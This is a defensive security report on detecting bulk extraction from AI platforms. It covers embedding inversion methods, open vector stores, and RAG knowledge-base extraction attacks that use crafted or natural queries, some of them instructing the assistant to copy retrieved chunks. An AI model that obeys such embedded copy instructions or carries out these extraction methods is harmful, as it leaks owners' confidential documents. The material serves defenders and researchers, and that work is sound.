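# Data loss prevention for AI platforms: detecting bulk extraction of embeddings, knowledge bases, training data and models

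## What an AI platform can lose, and why ordinary data loss prevention misses it

Data loss prevention (DLP) is the set of tools and rules that detect or stop protected data leaving an organisation. Conventional DLP mostly watches files and messages, such as email attachments, uploads to websites and copies on memory sticks. An AI platform can lose data through the answers it gives to anyone with permission to ask questions. Those answers can contain pieces of private documents, passages from the model's training data, or enough of the model's ability for someone to imitate it. Bulk extraction means collecting a large share of such an asset, usually through many requests that each look acceptable.

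### One question through a company assistant

Many company assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software fetches relevant passages from a private document collection, the knowledge base, and gives them to a language model to answer from. Before anyone asks a question, software cuts the documents into chunks, often a few paragraphs long, and passes each chunk to an embedding model. The model returns an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. These lists are useful because two sentences with the same meaning get nearby lists even if they share few words, as *Improving Data Loss Prevention accuracy with AI-powered context analysis*, a post by Weaver, Shen and Johnson for the network company Cloudflare, describes. An embedding store, also called a vector database, holds the lists, normally together with the chunks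 or pointers to them.

Suppose a sales employee asks what discount a distributor in Brazil can have. The assistant's software turns the question into an embedding. The store compares this with the embeddings it holds, commonly by the cosine of the angle between them, and returns the nearest chunks, say five. The software then puts the question and the chunks into the model's prompt, and the model writes an answer, often with links to the source documents. The employee reads a two-sentence answer, but the store has returned five chunks to produce it.

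Data can leave at several points along this path. When the company loads documents, text and embeddings often cross its network boundary, because outside firms run many embedding services and vector databases. Anyone who reaches the store's own interface may be able to query it directly or export everything. If the company does not run the model itself, the prompt and its chunks go to the model's provider. The answer delivers the content of the chunks to whoever asked. It can also include material the model memorised in training, whether or not the search found anything relevant.

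### Four assets and two ways to take them

Embeddings are worth stealing because a technique called embedding inversion can reconstruct some or all of a text from the list of numbers that represents it. A thief who copies the store can also search the collection by meaning without leaving further traces in the owner's logs.

The knowledge base holds information a competitor or an extortionist would want, such as prices, contracts and designs. It can include most of an organisation's internal documents, according to *RAG Databases*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks kept by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation.

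Training data may contain personal information or other protected material, and a model can memorise some of it word for word. A rival may also want the data itself, since collecting and cleaning a good specialist dataset is expensive.

Customers pay for a model's behaviour, and someone with a copy can get that behaviour without paying the provider. MITRE's *Extract AI Model* lists two motives, avoiding per-query charges and stealing intellectual property. Both are involved in the distillation campaigns against commercial models, in which one developer trains its model on the answers of another developer's model.

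A thief can take embeddings, knowledge bases, training data or models by direct access, through stolen credentials, a database open to the internet, or an unauthorised export command. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Web Service* records a campaign in which intruders took customer data from the business software Salesforce through its legitimate interfaces, including Data Loader, its tool for moving records in bulk. The familiar defences of access control, credential hygiene and export alerts apply here.

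When someone extracts data through permitted queries, the account is valid, the request is one the service exists to answer, and the permission check passes. An intruder with a stolen password can also do this by asking the assistant instead of exporting the database, so the two routes differ in how the data leaves, not in how the person got in. MITRE's *Data from AI Services* points out that an AI agent may have access to sources that its users cannot open themselves, which lets an adversary use the agent to collect data that an ordinary account could not reach.

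MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems and the source of most of these entries, makes nearly the same distinction. It puts conventional theft under *Exfiltration via Cyber Means* (as listed in PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the catalogue) and leakage of training data or of the model through queries under *Exfiltration via AI Inference API*. Collection from a knowledge base is in a separate branch. The catalogue changes quickly. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports a switch to monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a single project.

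The other common reference is the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of risks for software built on large language models. OWASP (2026), an open security community whose lists many companies use as checklists, published the current edition on 3 August 2026. Bulk extraction has no entry of its own, so a defender has to look under sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption, and vector and embedding weaknesses. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists these second, sixth and ninth. Model copying is the least obvious case. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from the previous edition, included it because copying a model depends on the same uncontrolled querying that can exhaust a service or run up its costs.

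The ranks are a poor guide to how often each risk occurs. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's reading of the new edition, reports that a vote among practitioners carries three quarters of the weight and 7,714 recorded incidents carry only one quarter. Quiet extraction through valid accounts may also never enter a public incident database.

### How conventional DLP recognises data

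The oldest method is pattern matching. A rule describes the shape of a sensitive item, usually as a regular expression (a formal description of a string of characters), and the tool scans text for it. Microsoft's *Credit card number* gives a typical rule: 14 to 19 digits that pass the Luhn check. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts nine from any result above nine, and adds everything up. The total must be divisible by ten. Nine in ten random strings of digits fail, so the check filters out most order numbers and serial numbers without rejecting valid card numbers.

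Many identifiers have no checksum, so the tool checks the nearby text for supporting evidence. In an example from Microsoft's *Learn about sensitive information types*, a nine-digit number counts as a US social security number only if an account number, name or date of birth appears within 250 characters. More evidence raises the confidence level of a match, and the administrator sets the level at which a rule acts. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real cases.

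Fingerprinting protects whole documents. The administrator uploads a standard form, such as a blank patent application, and the software stores a hash (a short code computed from the text) that represents the form's pattern of words. Microsoft's *Document fingerprinting* lets the administrator require a file to match between 30% and 90% of that pattern. The feature misses documents that lack the form's original text, and an organisation can hold only about 100 fingerprints. Skyhigh Security's *About Enhanced Index Document Matching (IDM) Fingerprints* describes a broader version that indexes ordinary documents and detects any part of their text, again above a set percentage.

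Labels and volume rules depend less on analyzing the content. Staff or software label a file as confidential, and the DLP tool blocks labeled files from being sent to certain places. A volume rule counts the files or bytes each person moves and raises an alarm when the amount is unusual.

### Why these checks miss extraction

Tools that search for words or digits cannot detect sensitive content in embeddings. When a document containing a card number is converted to an embedding, it becomes a list of decimals in which the card number does not appear, so there is no number for a regular expression to match or a Luhn check to validate. Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* reports that companies send these lists to outside services over ordinary encrypted web connections, and that DLP products cannot interpret this data.

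The databases do not fill the gap. *VectorSmuggle* (Wanger, 2026) found that the major products do not appear to check by default whether incoming embeddings are statistically unusual, and showed that an insider with write access could hide other data in the embeddings while searches kept working. In tests on more than 26,000 chunks, standard anomaly detectors reliably caught several of the hiding methods but missed one in every setting tested. Wanger also proposes a defence, a cryptographic signature on each embedding, so he has some interest in the problem seeming large. The signature would expose tampering but would not prevent or detect the copying of unaltered embeddings.

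Paraphrasing makes leaks from a knowledge base hard to detect. A model usually answers in its own words, so an answer can convey everything that matters in a contract clause while sharing few phrases with it. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (2026) proposes hiding markers in documents, but acknowledges that no existing technique of this kind survives rewriting. The paper argues that rewriting still burdens a thief, who must run a language model over every stolen file, lose time and detail, and risk discovery in the process. That argument is much weaker for a RAG assistant, because the victim's own model does the rewriting as part of the normal service. The thief still loses some detail but avoids most of the other burdens.

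Even perfect recognition of the text would leave the hardest problem, which is telling bulk extraction from normal use. The assistant exists to tell permitted people what the documents contain, so a match between an answer and a confidential document usually means the system is working. The harm comes from the total amount extracted. If a knowledge base has 20,000 chunks and the assistant draws on five per answer, extracting all of it would take at least 4,000 questions, and in practice rather more, because searches return some chunks repeatedly. Forty accounts asking five questions each per day would reach 4,000 in 20 working days. None of those accounts would have to be busy, and none of the questions would have to look different from the one about the Brazilian distributor. The extraction would show up in coverage, the share of the chunks that an account or group of accounts has received,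 but a tool that inspects one request at a time never computes it.

### How DLP products have adapted

The main sources on what DLP products now do with AI assistants are the vendors' own technical documents. They describe functions in enough detail to be good evidence of what a product checks, but they give almost no measured error rates, so they are poor evidence of how well the checks work.

The adaptations mostly concern what goes into the model. In November 2024, Microsoft introduced rules that keep files with chosen labels out of the answers of Copilot, its assistant for company mail and documents. It later added a scan of the user's prompt, and Copilot refuses to process a request if the scan finds sensitive text such as a card number or the code name of a secret merger. According to Microsoft's documentation, the scan covers typed text but not files uploaded to the prompt, and an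 item that the label rule excludes can still appear among an answer's citations. Copilot respects the permissions of the person asking, which limits what any one account can reach. But the documentation describes no inspection of the finished answer, and no count of how many documents a user has drawn on over a week or a month.

Label rules also depend on the filter working. In January 2026, customers noticed that Copilot was using confidential emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels and a DLP policy. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) traces the fault to a coding error that Microsoft acknowledged in a 3 February advisory. The leak was accidental and involved no bulk extraction, but a record of which items reached which answers would have shown the fault directly. A defender needs the same record to measure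 coverage.

Companies that build their own controls have also tended to focus on data sent to outside AI models. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a payments company's gateway to such models, which can block a request, mask the sensitive parts, or replace them with realistic substitutes and restore the originals in the response. The gateway is meant to keep customers' data from the model provider, and the paper presents it as a way to reduce exposure, without guaranteeing that nothing gets through.

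Another line of work tries to judge a text's meaning. Cloudflare's tool embeds the text around a pattern match and compares it with earlier matches that the customer marked as right or wrong. Weaver and colleagues report a significant fall in false alarms on their own staff's traffic, but give no figure. The check adds about 400 milliseconds to each request that matches a rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) lets an organisation describe in ordinary language what counts as sensitive, because pattern matching cannot distinguish a live access key from an example in a manual. Both methods improve on ordinary DLP by judging each text more accurately, but they don't address bulk extraction, where each text would pass an accurate check on its own.

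Microsoft's cumulative exfiltration activities detection is the closest that conventional products come to judging a total. It adds up one user's transfers over time and compares the sum with what the organisation's users normally moved in the past 30 days, or with the norm for the user's peers. The idea suits an AI platform well, but a defender has to count chunks received instead of files sent out, and add up across accounts that may belong to one attacker.

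Any such comparison needs a baseline, which is the measured distribution of normal usage, and a threshold, the value above which the system raises an alarm. The detection rate is the share of real extraction cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate cases that do. Precision is the share of alarms that turn out to be real extraction. If a rule flags 45 of 50 extracting accounts and 10 of 1,000 honest ones, its detection rate is 90%, its false positive rate is 1% and its precision is 45 out of 55, or about 82%. Vendors like to quote the detection rate, but precision determines how much of reviewers' work is spent on false alarms. If the other two rates stay the same, precision drops steeply when extraction is rare. Weaver and colleagues describe how reviewers in ordinary DLP tire of noisy alerts and customers stop relying on the product.

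## Copying an embedding store and turning embeddings back into text

Anyone who can reach an embedding store's interface directly, rather than through the assistant, can copy the store in two ways. The first is to export it using functions that owners need for backups and migrations. These functions list the store's collections (named groups of records) and return everything in a collection page by page. Each record holds an identifier, an embedding and often the text of the chunk. The second way is to send many varied search queries, which each return a few records, until the client has collected most of the store.

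Copying by search is slower, but the number of requests can still be modest. If a store holds 20,000 chunks and its interface allows 100 results per search, a full copy needs at least 200 searches, and more in practice because results overlap. If each search returned 100 records at random, 200 searches would reach about 63% of the store and 600 about 95%. Real searches do worse because some records lie close to very few queries, but even a few thousand requests is light traffic for a busy application. At 1,536 numbers per embedding and four bytes per number, all 20,000 embeddings take up only about 123 megabytes, which a rule that flags large transfers could easily miss.

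A read-only credential may be enough for either method, because an export only reads records. The product and its settings determine whether such a credential can list a whole collection, how many results one search can return, and whether the log shows which records went out. An owner can find out by running an export with the assistant's own credential and then looking for that export in the logs.

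### Stores left open to the internet

Some stores don't even require a credential. Chroma, an open-source vector store, leaves authentication off unless the operator turns it on. In April 2025 the security company UpGuard (2025) surveyed 1,170 internet-facing Chroma databases and got data from 406 of them using only the ordinary calls that list collections and fetch their contents. Most of the 406 held little more than experiments, so the count overstates the harm, but one contained customer-support chats and another leaked personal information about contributors to the design platform Canva. My Jedai, a very small Russian company whose customers build their own chatbots, ran the store with the Canva data. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* reports that My Jedai secured it within a day of hearing about the problem.

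Orca Security, which sells tools for finding such exposures, describes open stores on several platforms that held medical records, passwords and facial-recognition data. One indexed a company's support tickets, in which customers had included working passwords. Orca's researchers were able to use those passwords to log in to accounts on other services. A thief could have found the valuable chunks with a few searches for text about passwords, without copying the whole store.

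Authentication would have kept strangers out of these stores, but it doesn't help if an attacker can exploit a flaw before the server checks permissions. In *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, Tonglet (2026) disclosed that Chroma's Python server could load a model chosen by the client before checking whether the client had access, which let an outsider run code on the machine. An intruder who can run code there may be able to read the database files directly, without any export appearing in the store's request log.

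A thief who copies embeddings stored with their text can read the text directly. Some owners therefore send only embeddings to the company that hosts their database. The host's search returns identifiers, and the owner's software looks up the matching text. Embeddings also pass through caches and between services without their text. How safe this is depends on how much of the text someone can reconstruct from the embeddings.

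### How iterative inversion works

*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) showed that nearly all of a short text can be recovered from its embedding. The paper's method, Vec2Text, searches for the text whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the stolen one. A similarity of exactly 1 almost certainly means the text is right, because different texts very rarely share an embedding. Trying every possible text is infeasible, so Vec2Text uses two trained models to narrow the search.

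The first model, the inverter, has been trained on millions of texts paired with their embeddings. It turns the stolen embedding into a rough draft of the original text. The attacker's software sends this draft to the embedding model that the victim used to get the draft's embedding. The second model, the corrector, uses the draft, both embeddings and the difference between them to produce a better draft. The software repeats the embedding and correction steps, for up to 50 rounds in the experiments. The most accurate version keeps several drafts in each round and continues with those whose embeddings are closest to the stolen one.

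In one of the paper's examples, the hidden text was a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter born on 25 August 1954 in Ebingen. The first draft had the right name but gave his birth as 11 August 1974 in Erlangen, and its similarity to the target was 0.85. The second draft corrected the year, and the third corrected the day and the town. The fourth added a missing comma and matched exactly.

Vec2Text recovers far more texts when it is given the embedding of each draft. In a simpler version of the search, it recovered 52% of texts exactly after 50 rounds, while a version without those embeddings recovered 4.2%.

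Exact recovery falls quickly as passages get longer. Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token passages exactly (a token is a word or part of one) from embeddings made by GTR-base, an openly available model. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it recovered 60.9% of passages averaging about 32 tokens but only 8% of those averaging about 81, though it still recovered most of the individual words in the longer passages. Sensitive details can be recovered even when the full text is not. Morris and colleagues ran the attack on the first 32 tokens of hospital notes containing invented patient names, and recovered 89% of the full names but only 26% of the excerpts exactly.

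These figures are three years old, and the tests stopped at 128 tokens, which is shorter than many chunks. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested the method on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters and at most five rounds of correction. Ignoring differences in capitals and surrounding spaces, it recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general instructions and 9.8% of code snippets from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. The corresponding figures for Mistral's embedding model were 31.6%, 18.5% and 7%. Training the attack on the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five GPUs.

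Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" probably account for part of the health figure, and there was no control to show how much a language model could guess without the embedding. The shorter search and the different texts probably explain much of the drop from 2023, because GTR-base, the model that gave the 92% result that year, gave between 6% and 15% in the new tests. The lower rates therefore don't mean that newer models are safer.

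### Attacks that need less

Vec2Text needs access to the victim's embedding model and millions of text–embedding pairs from it. These are cheap to get for a commercial model, because anyone can buy embeddings of public text. Morris and colleagues put the cost of embedding five million passages at $35 in 2023. *Zero2Text* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls the requirement prohibitive, but it is a serious obstacle only if the victim runs a private embedding model, since the attacker would then have to send millions of texts through the victim's own system.

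*ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reduced the number of pairs needed to about a thousand. The attacker first trains a decoder on public text to turn embeddings from their own model back into words. They then use the leaked pairs to compute the matrix that converts the victim's embeddings into the attacker's with the smallest total squared error. With 1,000 pairs, ALGEN scored about 41 out of 100 on embeddings from two OpenAI models, using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the original wording is recovered in the same order. The decoder scored only 54 even on the attacker's own embeddings, so the conversion lost fairly little.

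Chen and colleagues also describe the attack as partially successful with a single leaked pair, but it scored about 10, compared with 7 for random embeddings, so one pair helps very little. The kind of text also matters. When Kim and colleagues supplied ALGEN with pairs from general web text and tested it on other collections, it scored only about 14 or 15 on most of the embedding models. *LAGO* (2025) extends the approach across languages, using the similarity between them to make up for a shortage of samples.

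Zero2Text, a method from Kim and colleagues, needs no leaked pairs or advance training. A language model proposes many possible next words, and the software sends the most promising partial sentences to the victim's embedding model. It uses the results to improve its estimates for the candidates it did not send, keeps the ten best sentences, and moves on to the next word. With standard settings, it reached ROUGE-L scores of about 25 on OpenAI's two newer embedding models, which usually means it recovered the subject and some of the wording. In one example, it named BACnet, a communication protocol, and correctly connected it with building automation, but its sentence differed from the original.

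Kim and colleagues report large gains over Vec2Text, but they limited Vec2Text to 1,000 training pairs, so the comparison shows little about an attacker who has millions. Zero2Text sent an average of 2,180 queries to the embedding model for each text it reconstructed. At that rate, reconstructing a store of 20,000 chunks would take nearly 44 million queries. A company that runs its own embedding model could hardly miss them, but with a commercial model, only the provider would see them. *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Xiao, 2026) presents a method designed to avoid repeated re-embedding, which would eliminate this query traffic.

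*Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) compares reconstruction attacks and reports that each one needs either access to the embedding model or leaked pairs. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, had already found a way to extract some information with neither. Their software, vec2vec, translates embeddings from an unknown model into those of a model the attacker can use. This works because different models arrange texts in similar patterns. If one model places two contracts close together and far from a recipe, another model probably does too. Training rewards translations that statistically resemble real embeddings from the known model, preserve the distances between texts, and return to the original embedding when translated back.

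Jha and colleagues tested this on 50 Enron emails and passed the translated embeddings to an existing inversion method. For the best pair of models, a language model judged that 80% of the results revealed information about the original email. This is a much looser standard than exact recovery. For example, a message about an expense report awaiting approval came back as a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement. Translation was less reliable for hospital records. For some pairs of related models, every translated embedding was closest to the correct record among 8,192, but for the worst pairs only about 1% were.

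Vec2vec also needs a large number of embeddings. For one pair of models, the share of correct matches was 92% with a million embeddings from the unknown model, 81% with 50,000, and 1% with 10,000. The training embeddings for both models came from the same collection of Wikipedia-based text, so a thief who has only the embeddings of a company's documents might need more.

None of the attacks above recovered a chunk of several paragraphs word for word. But names and subjects often make a document sensitive, and attacks have improved each year. Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text they came from, which seems right.

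### What the defences cost

The simplest defence is to add a small random amount to every number in an embedding. Morris and colleagues measured the effect on GTR-base with texts of up to 32 tokens. Search quality in the table is NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents rank near the top of the first ten results. BLEU scores the reconstruction from 0 to 100 by how many runs of words it shares with the original.

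| Size of noise | Search quality | Text recovered (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

Adding noise of 0.01 prevented most of the text recovery in this test and reduced search quality by only 2%. But the attack did not account for the noise, and Morris and colleagues warned that a better attack might do so.

Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) built such an attack in *Denoising-Aware Inversion*. They considered a system that adds noise to every embedding it returns, so both the stolen embedding and the embeddings of the attacker's drafts are noisy, and their errors add up when the two are compared. They trained a denoiser to clean both before the comparison. Training it requires no clean embeddings if the noise follows a normal distribution of known size, because a statistical formula can then estimate the denoiser's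 error from noisy examples alone. The attacker can measure the size of the noise by embedding the same text about ten times.

At noise of 0.01, this attack reached a BLEU score of 49 on GTR-base, while ordinary Vec2Text scored 13 on the same noisy embeddings and 63 on clean ones. At noise of 0.02, the new attack still scored 40. A defender cannot keep adding noise without harming search, because the noise accumulates over all the numbers in the embedding. With 768 numbers, noise of 0.01 moves the embedding by about 0.28, and noise of 0.1 moves it by about 2.8. Many systems scale embeddings to a length of 1, so the larger shift is nearly three times the length of the embedding itself, which is why search quality collapses in the table.

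The same trade-off applies to other forms of noise. Kim and colleagues tested two defences based on differential privacy, a mathematical framework for limiting what released data can reveal. The Zero2Text attack scored 25.6 on unprotected embeddings of medical abstracts and about 13.5 under the strongest settings. A random-noise control scored 9.7, so the strongest settings removed about three quarters of the attack's advantage over the control, although Kim and colleagues conclude that the defences fail. The results don't show whether search would still work at that level of noise.

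*Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) presents a defense that targets chosen sensitive concepts. On one benchmark it reduced leakage from 60% to 19%, but the embeddings' performance on their ordinary task fell from 74% to 65%. General-purpose noise lowered performance further, to 60%, and allowed more leakage than the targeted defense.

Multiplying all embeddings by a secret number gives them no protection. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, and an attacker can undo the multiplication by scaling each embedding back to length 1, as *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) points out.

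Ordinary encryption protects data on stolen disks and in intercepted traffic without affecting search rankings, but the store decrypts the data for anyone with a valid credential. Techniques for searching embeddings while they remain encrypted can also protect them from the hosting company. Their main drawback is extra computing time, which an owner would need to measure on their own store.

The easiest effective measure against a misused search credential is to have the store return identifiers instead of embeddings. Search quality stays the same because the store still ranks records using the full embeddings. The application then fetches the text for each identifier after checking the user's permissions. The store should also withhold exact similarity scores, because each score gives one equation about the numbers in a stored embedding. Someone who collects 768 independent scores for the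 same record can solve for a 768-number embedding. Returning identifiers doesn't protect against a stolen backup or a dishonest host, so the store also needs strict control over who can export or administer it.

Anomaly detectors are only a first filter against VectorSmuggle, which hides other data inside embeddings. Help Net Security reports that attackers who knew how the detectors worked could evade them completely. Wanger proposes a signature called VectorPin that covers each embedding, its source text and the name of the embedding model. A failed check shows whether someone altered the embedding, changed the text, substituted another model or used an unknown key.

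### What a defender can log

A useful log records the credential used for each request, the request type, whether the response included embeddings, and the identifiers of the records returned. Without the identifiers, a thousand searches that return the same popular record look the same as a thousand that return different records from across the store.

The number of embeddings returned is the easiest signal to interpret. An assistant needs the text of the nearest chunks but almost never their embeddings, so the normal count for its credential should be close to zero. Jobs that rebuild or migrate the index do need embeddings, and giving them a separate credential keeps their traffic from hiding a theft.

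Export calls are rare enough for defenders to check them against the schedule of backups and maintenance. Calls that list collections are also worth monitoring, especially from the assistant's credential, because an established application already has the name of the collection it uses. UpGuard's survey began with such a call, and an intruder in an unfamiliar store would probably start the same way.

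Counting the distinct records each credential receives detects copying through searches. The logging software can keep one bit per record for each credential and set it when the credential first receives that record. For a store of 20,000 records, this takes 2.5 kilobytes per credential. Suppose two credentials each receive 60,000 results in a month. One serves a help desk where people keep asking about the same problems, and it receives 3,000 distinct records. The other receives 19,000, nearly the whole store. Someone trying to solve for embeddings from similarity scores would instead receive the same few records hundreds of times, for different queries.

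The count will miss a thief who makes three searches for passwords. An intruder who runs code on the server may leave nothing in the request log, so detecting them requires the server's own records of file access and outgoing traffic.

How early an alarm has to come depends partly on the embedding model. Vec2vec recovered almost nothing useful from 10,000 embeddings of an unknown model, so stopping a copy at that point could substantially reduce the harm to an owner whose embedding model is private. With a commercial model that the thief can query, each stolen embedding can be inverted on its own, so even a small theft can expose text.

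## Extracting a knowledge base through an assistant's answers

Most users of a company assistant cannot access its embedding store and see only what the model writes. To copy the knowledge base with only this access, an attacker needs queries that retrieve new chunks and answers that reveal their contents.

In *LeakDojo*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) measured the two requirements separately. They ran six published attacks, with 200 queries each, against assistants built on four document collections and a range of recent models. They recorded how many different chunks the search returned, as a share of the maximum possible with 200 queries, and how often an answer reproduced a large part of a retrieved chunk. Multiplying the two figures gave a close estimate of how much leaked.

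One attack sent passages of web text followed by an instruction to copy the retrieved chunks. On a collection of Enron emails, its searches returned between 83% and 87% of the possible chunks, whichever model wrote the answers. With Gemini 3 Flash, 88.5% of the answers copied a chunk, and the attack obtained 72.3% of the possible total. With Qwen-3-235B, which almost never followed the instruction, it obtained 0.5%. On a collection of scientific papers, a different attack got Gemini to copy chunks in every answer but obtained only 6.7% of the possible total, because its searches kept returning the same chunks.

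Models that scored higher on an instruction-following test also tended to leak more, with a correlation of 0.58. Upgrading the model may therefore increase a company's risk, even if its documents and permissions stay the same.

### How attackers choose their queries

The earliest attacks used fixed lists of queries, such as passages from a web crawl or questions from a public dataset, with a copying instruction added to each. This takes little effort, but the attacker cannot adjust the queries to what the assistant has already revealed, so many queries return the same chunks.

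Later attacks steered each query away from what the attacker already had. DGEA (Dynamic Greedy Embedding Attack) keeps the embeddings of the stolen chunks, picks a point far from all of them, and swaps words in a query until its embedding lies near that point. The resulting query is usually unreadable. *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, 2026) found that DGEA does well only when it uses the same embedding model as the victim, because different models embed such nonsense text differently. Keeping the choice of embedding model private therefore hinders both this attack and embedding inversion.

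In *SNAPRAG*, Coşğun, Küpçü and colleagues (2026) got around the problem by starting from text the assistant had already revealed. Their software changes words in a stolen chunk until the chunk differs enough from earlier queries to fetch something new, while staying close to the collection's subject. The software needs only the attacker's own embedding model.

Other attackers have a language model write the queries. RAGThief gives the model a stolen chunk and asks it to continue the text, since the real continuation is probably in the knowledge base too. CopyBreak, by the same researchers, alternates between extending stolen passages and writing about new subjects. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) automated the whole routine with a freely available model, aiming to maximise the estimated share of the knowledge base covered.

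Unlike these attacks, which all tell the assistant to copy, IKEA (Implicit Knowledge Extraction Attack) uses ordinary questions about subjects that are likely to be in the collection. It drops subjects that produce nothing and sends more questions about subjects close to those that produce useful answers.

*Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents RAGCrawler, an attack that also uses natural questions but plans them from a knowledge graph, a record of the things named in the answers so far and the relations between them. Suppose a technical support assistant has explained the cause and the fix of a replication fault and a login fault, but only the cause of a storage fault. The graph has no fix for the storage fault, so the attacker next asks how to repair it, as any customer with that fault would.

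### How coverage grows

A simple model gives a sense of how many queries an attacker needs. Suppose a knowledge base has N chunks and each query returns k of them at random. One query misses any particular chunk with probability 1 − k/N, and q queries all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^q. If k is small compared with N, this is very close to exp(−qk/N). The expected coverage is therefore

coverage ≈ 1 − exp(−qk/N)

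and the number of queries needed to reach a coverage of c is about (N/k) × ln(1/(1 − c)).

If a knowledge base holds 10,000 chunks and each query returns five, an attacker needs about 1,386 queries to copy half of it and about 4,605 to copy 90%. If no chunk were ever returned twice, the attacker would need only 1,000 and 1,800. Repeats become more common as the copy grows. Once the attacker has 90% of the chunks, each query adds only half a new chunk on average.

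This formula depends only on the total number of results, so spreading the queries over many accounts does not slow the attack. The forty accounts in the earlier example could copy 20,000 chunks in 20 working days only if their searches never returned the same chunk twice. With random repeats, they would need about 46 working days to copy 90% of the chunks.

Real searches are much less even. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) describes an effect called hubness, in which a few embeddings lie close to many queries. The search returns these "hubs" repeatedly, even for questions they barely relate to, and rarely returns most other chunks.

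The imbalance can be extreme. In a *HypRAG* (2026) test with 100,000 passages, 6,980 queries and ten results per query, searches using the worst embedding method never returned 97.45% of the passages. Random retrieval would have missed about 50%. A search that poor would also fail legitimate users, so the share missed by a working assistant should fall between the two figures.

Changing the embedding model can increase or decrease how much of a collection an attacker extracts. When Yao and colleagues replaced one widely used model with another, RAGCrawler's coverage of a collection of COVID-19 papers rose from 49.4% to 76.5%, but its coverage of a collection of medical dialogues fell from 80.7% to 72.8%. An owner can only find out how evenly a store returns its chunks by measuring it on that store.

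### Six attacks compared

Published attacks are hard to compare because each paper chose its own documents, models and measures. Qi and colleagues ran six attacks against four defences on the same four collections: medical questions and answers, Enron emails, *Harry Potter* text and a Pokémon encyclopedia. Three of the attacks were simple baselines with a random element.

Their retrieval score is the number of distinct target chunks the searches returned, divided by the total number of chunks returned, including repeats. It measures how rarely the results repeat, so it can't be read as the share of the knowledge base that the attack obtained. Suppose 200 queries return five chunks each, and the 1,000 results include 609 distinct target chunks. The score is 60.9% whatever the size of the knowledge base, but coverage is about 61% if the knowledge base has 1,000 chunks and about 6% if it has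 10,000.

The table shows the average score with and without a similarity cut-off, which makes the search discard any chunk that is not close enough to the query.

| Attack | How it makes its queries | No cut-off | With cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | A language model writes random sentences | 11.7% | 6.0% |
| Random tokens | Software joins random pieces of words | 20.3% | 11.2% |
| Random embeddings | Software edits text towards a random point typical of ordinary English | 56.9% | 28.7% |
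| DGEA | Software edits text towards a point far from the stolen chunks | 60.9% | 24.0% |
| CopyBreak | A language model extends stolen text or tries new subjects | 26.5% | 22.4% |
| IKEA | A language model asks natural questions | 24.5% | 31.3% |

Without a defence, DGEA wasted the fewest results. The similarity cut-off reduced its score by more than half, because a query built to be far from known chunks is often far from every chunk. On the medical collection, similarity scores clustered around 0.2 for DGEA's results and around 0.4 for those of CopyBreak and IKEA. A cut-off of 0.3 therefore falls between the scores for DGEA's machine-edited queries and those for the other two attacks' natural ones.

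IKEA's higher score doesn't necessarily mean that the cut-off helped it steal more. Discarding weak matches reduces the total number of results, so the share of results that are different chunks can rise even if the number of different chunks falls. The cut-off may also have helped IKEA tell productive subjects from unproductive ones, because IKEA adapts to the answers it gets.

Qi and colleagues then modified all six attacks so that each new query had to differ from earlier queries as well as from the stolen chunks. Every score improved, with DGEA rising from 60.9% to 67.2% without the cut-off and IKEA from 31.3% to 36.5% with it. Published results may therefore understate what a slightly more careful attacker could do.

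### Why natural questions get through

The other defences in the benchmark also depend on signs that are absent from natural questions. A language model that screens queries checks for requests to copy, which IKEA's queries don't contain. An instruction not to disclose raw documents has little effect when the user asks only for an explanation. Summarising the retrieved text removes its exact wording, which an assistant answering in its own words wouldn't repeat anyway.

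In exchange, the attacker recovers little of the original wording. On a collection of Vietnamese medical questions, Qi and colleagues scored the overlap between the answers and the retrieved text at 99 out of 100 for DGEA and 2 for IKEA. When Coşğun and colleagues tested RAGCrawler on five collections, its searches reached between 38% and 84% of the documents, but the answers reproduced at most 1% of them closely enough to count as recovered text.

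How much this protects an owner depends on why the documents are valuable. Someone republishing a licensed encyclopedia needs the text, but a competitor looking for prices or the fix for the storage fault needs only the facts.

To test how useful the facts in RAGCrawler's stolen answers were, Yao and colleagues built substitute assistants from those answers and asked them the standard questions that come with three of the collections. The substitutes answered between 38% and 53% of the questions, though not necessarily correctly, and refused the rest. Their answers had an average similarity to the original assistant's of 0.59 to 0.70, where 1 means the same meaning, so they copied the service only partially.

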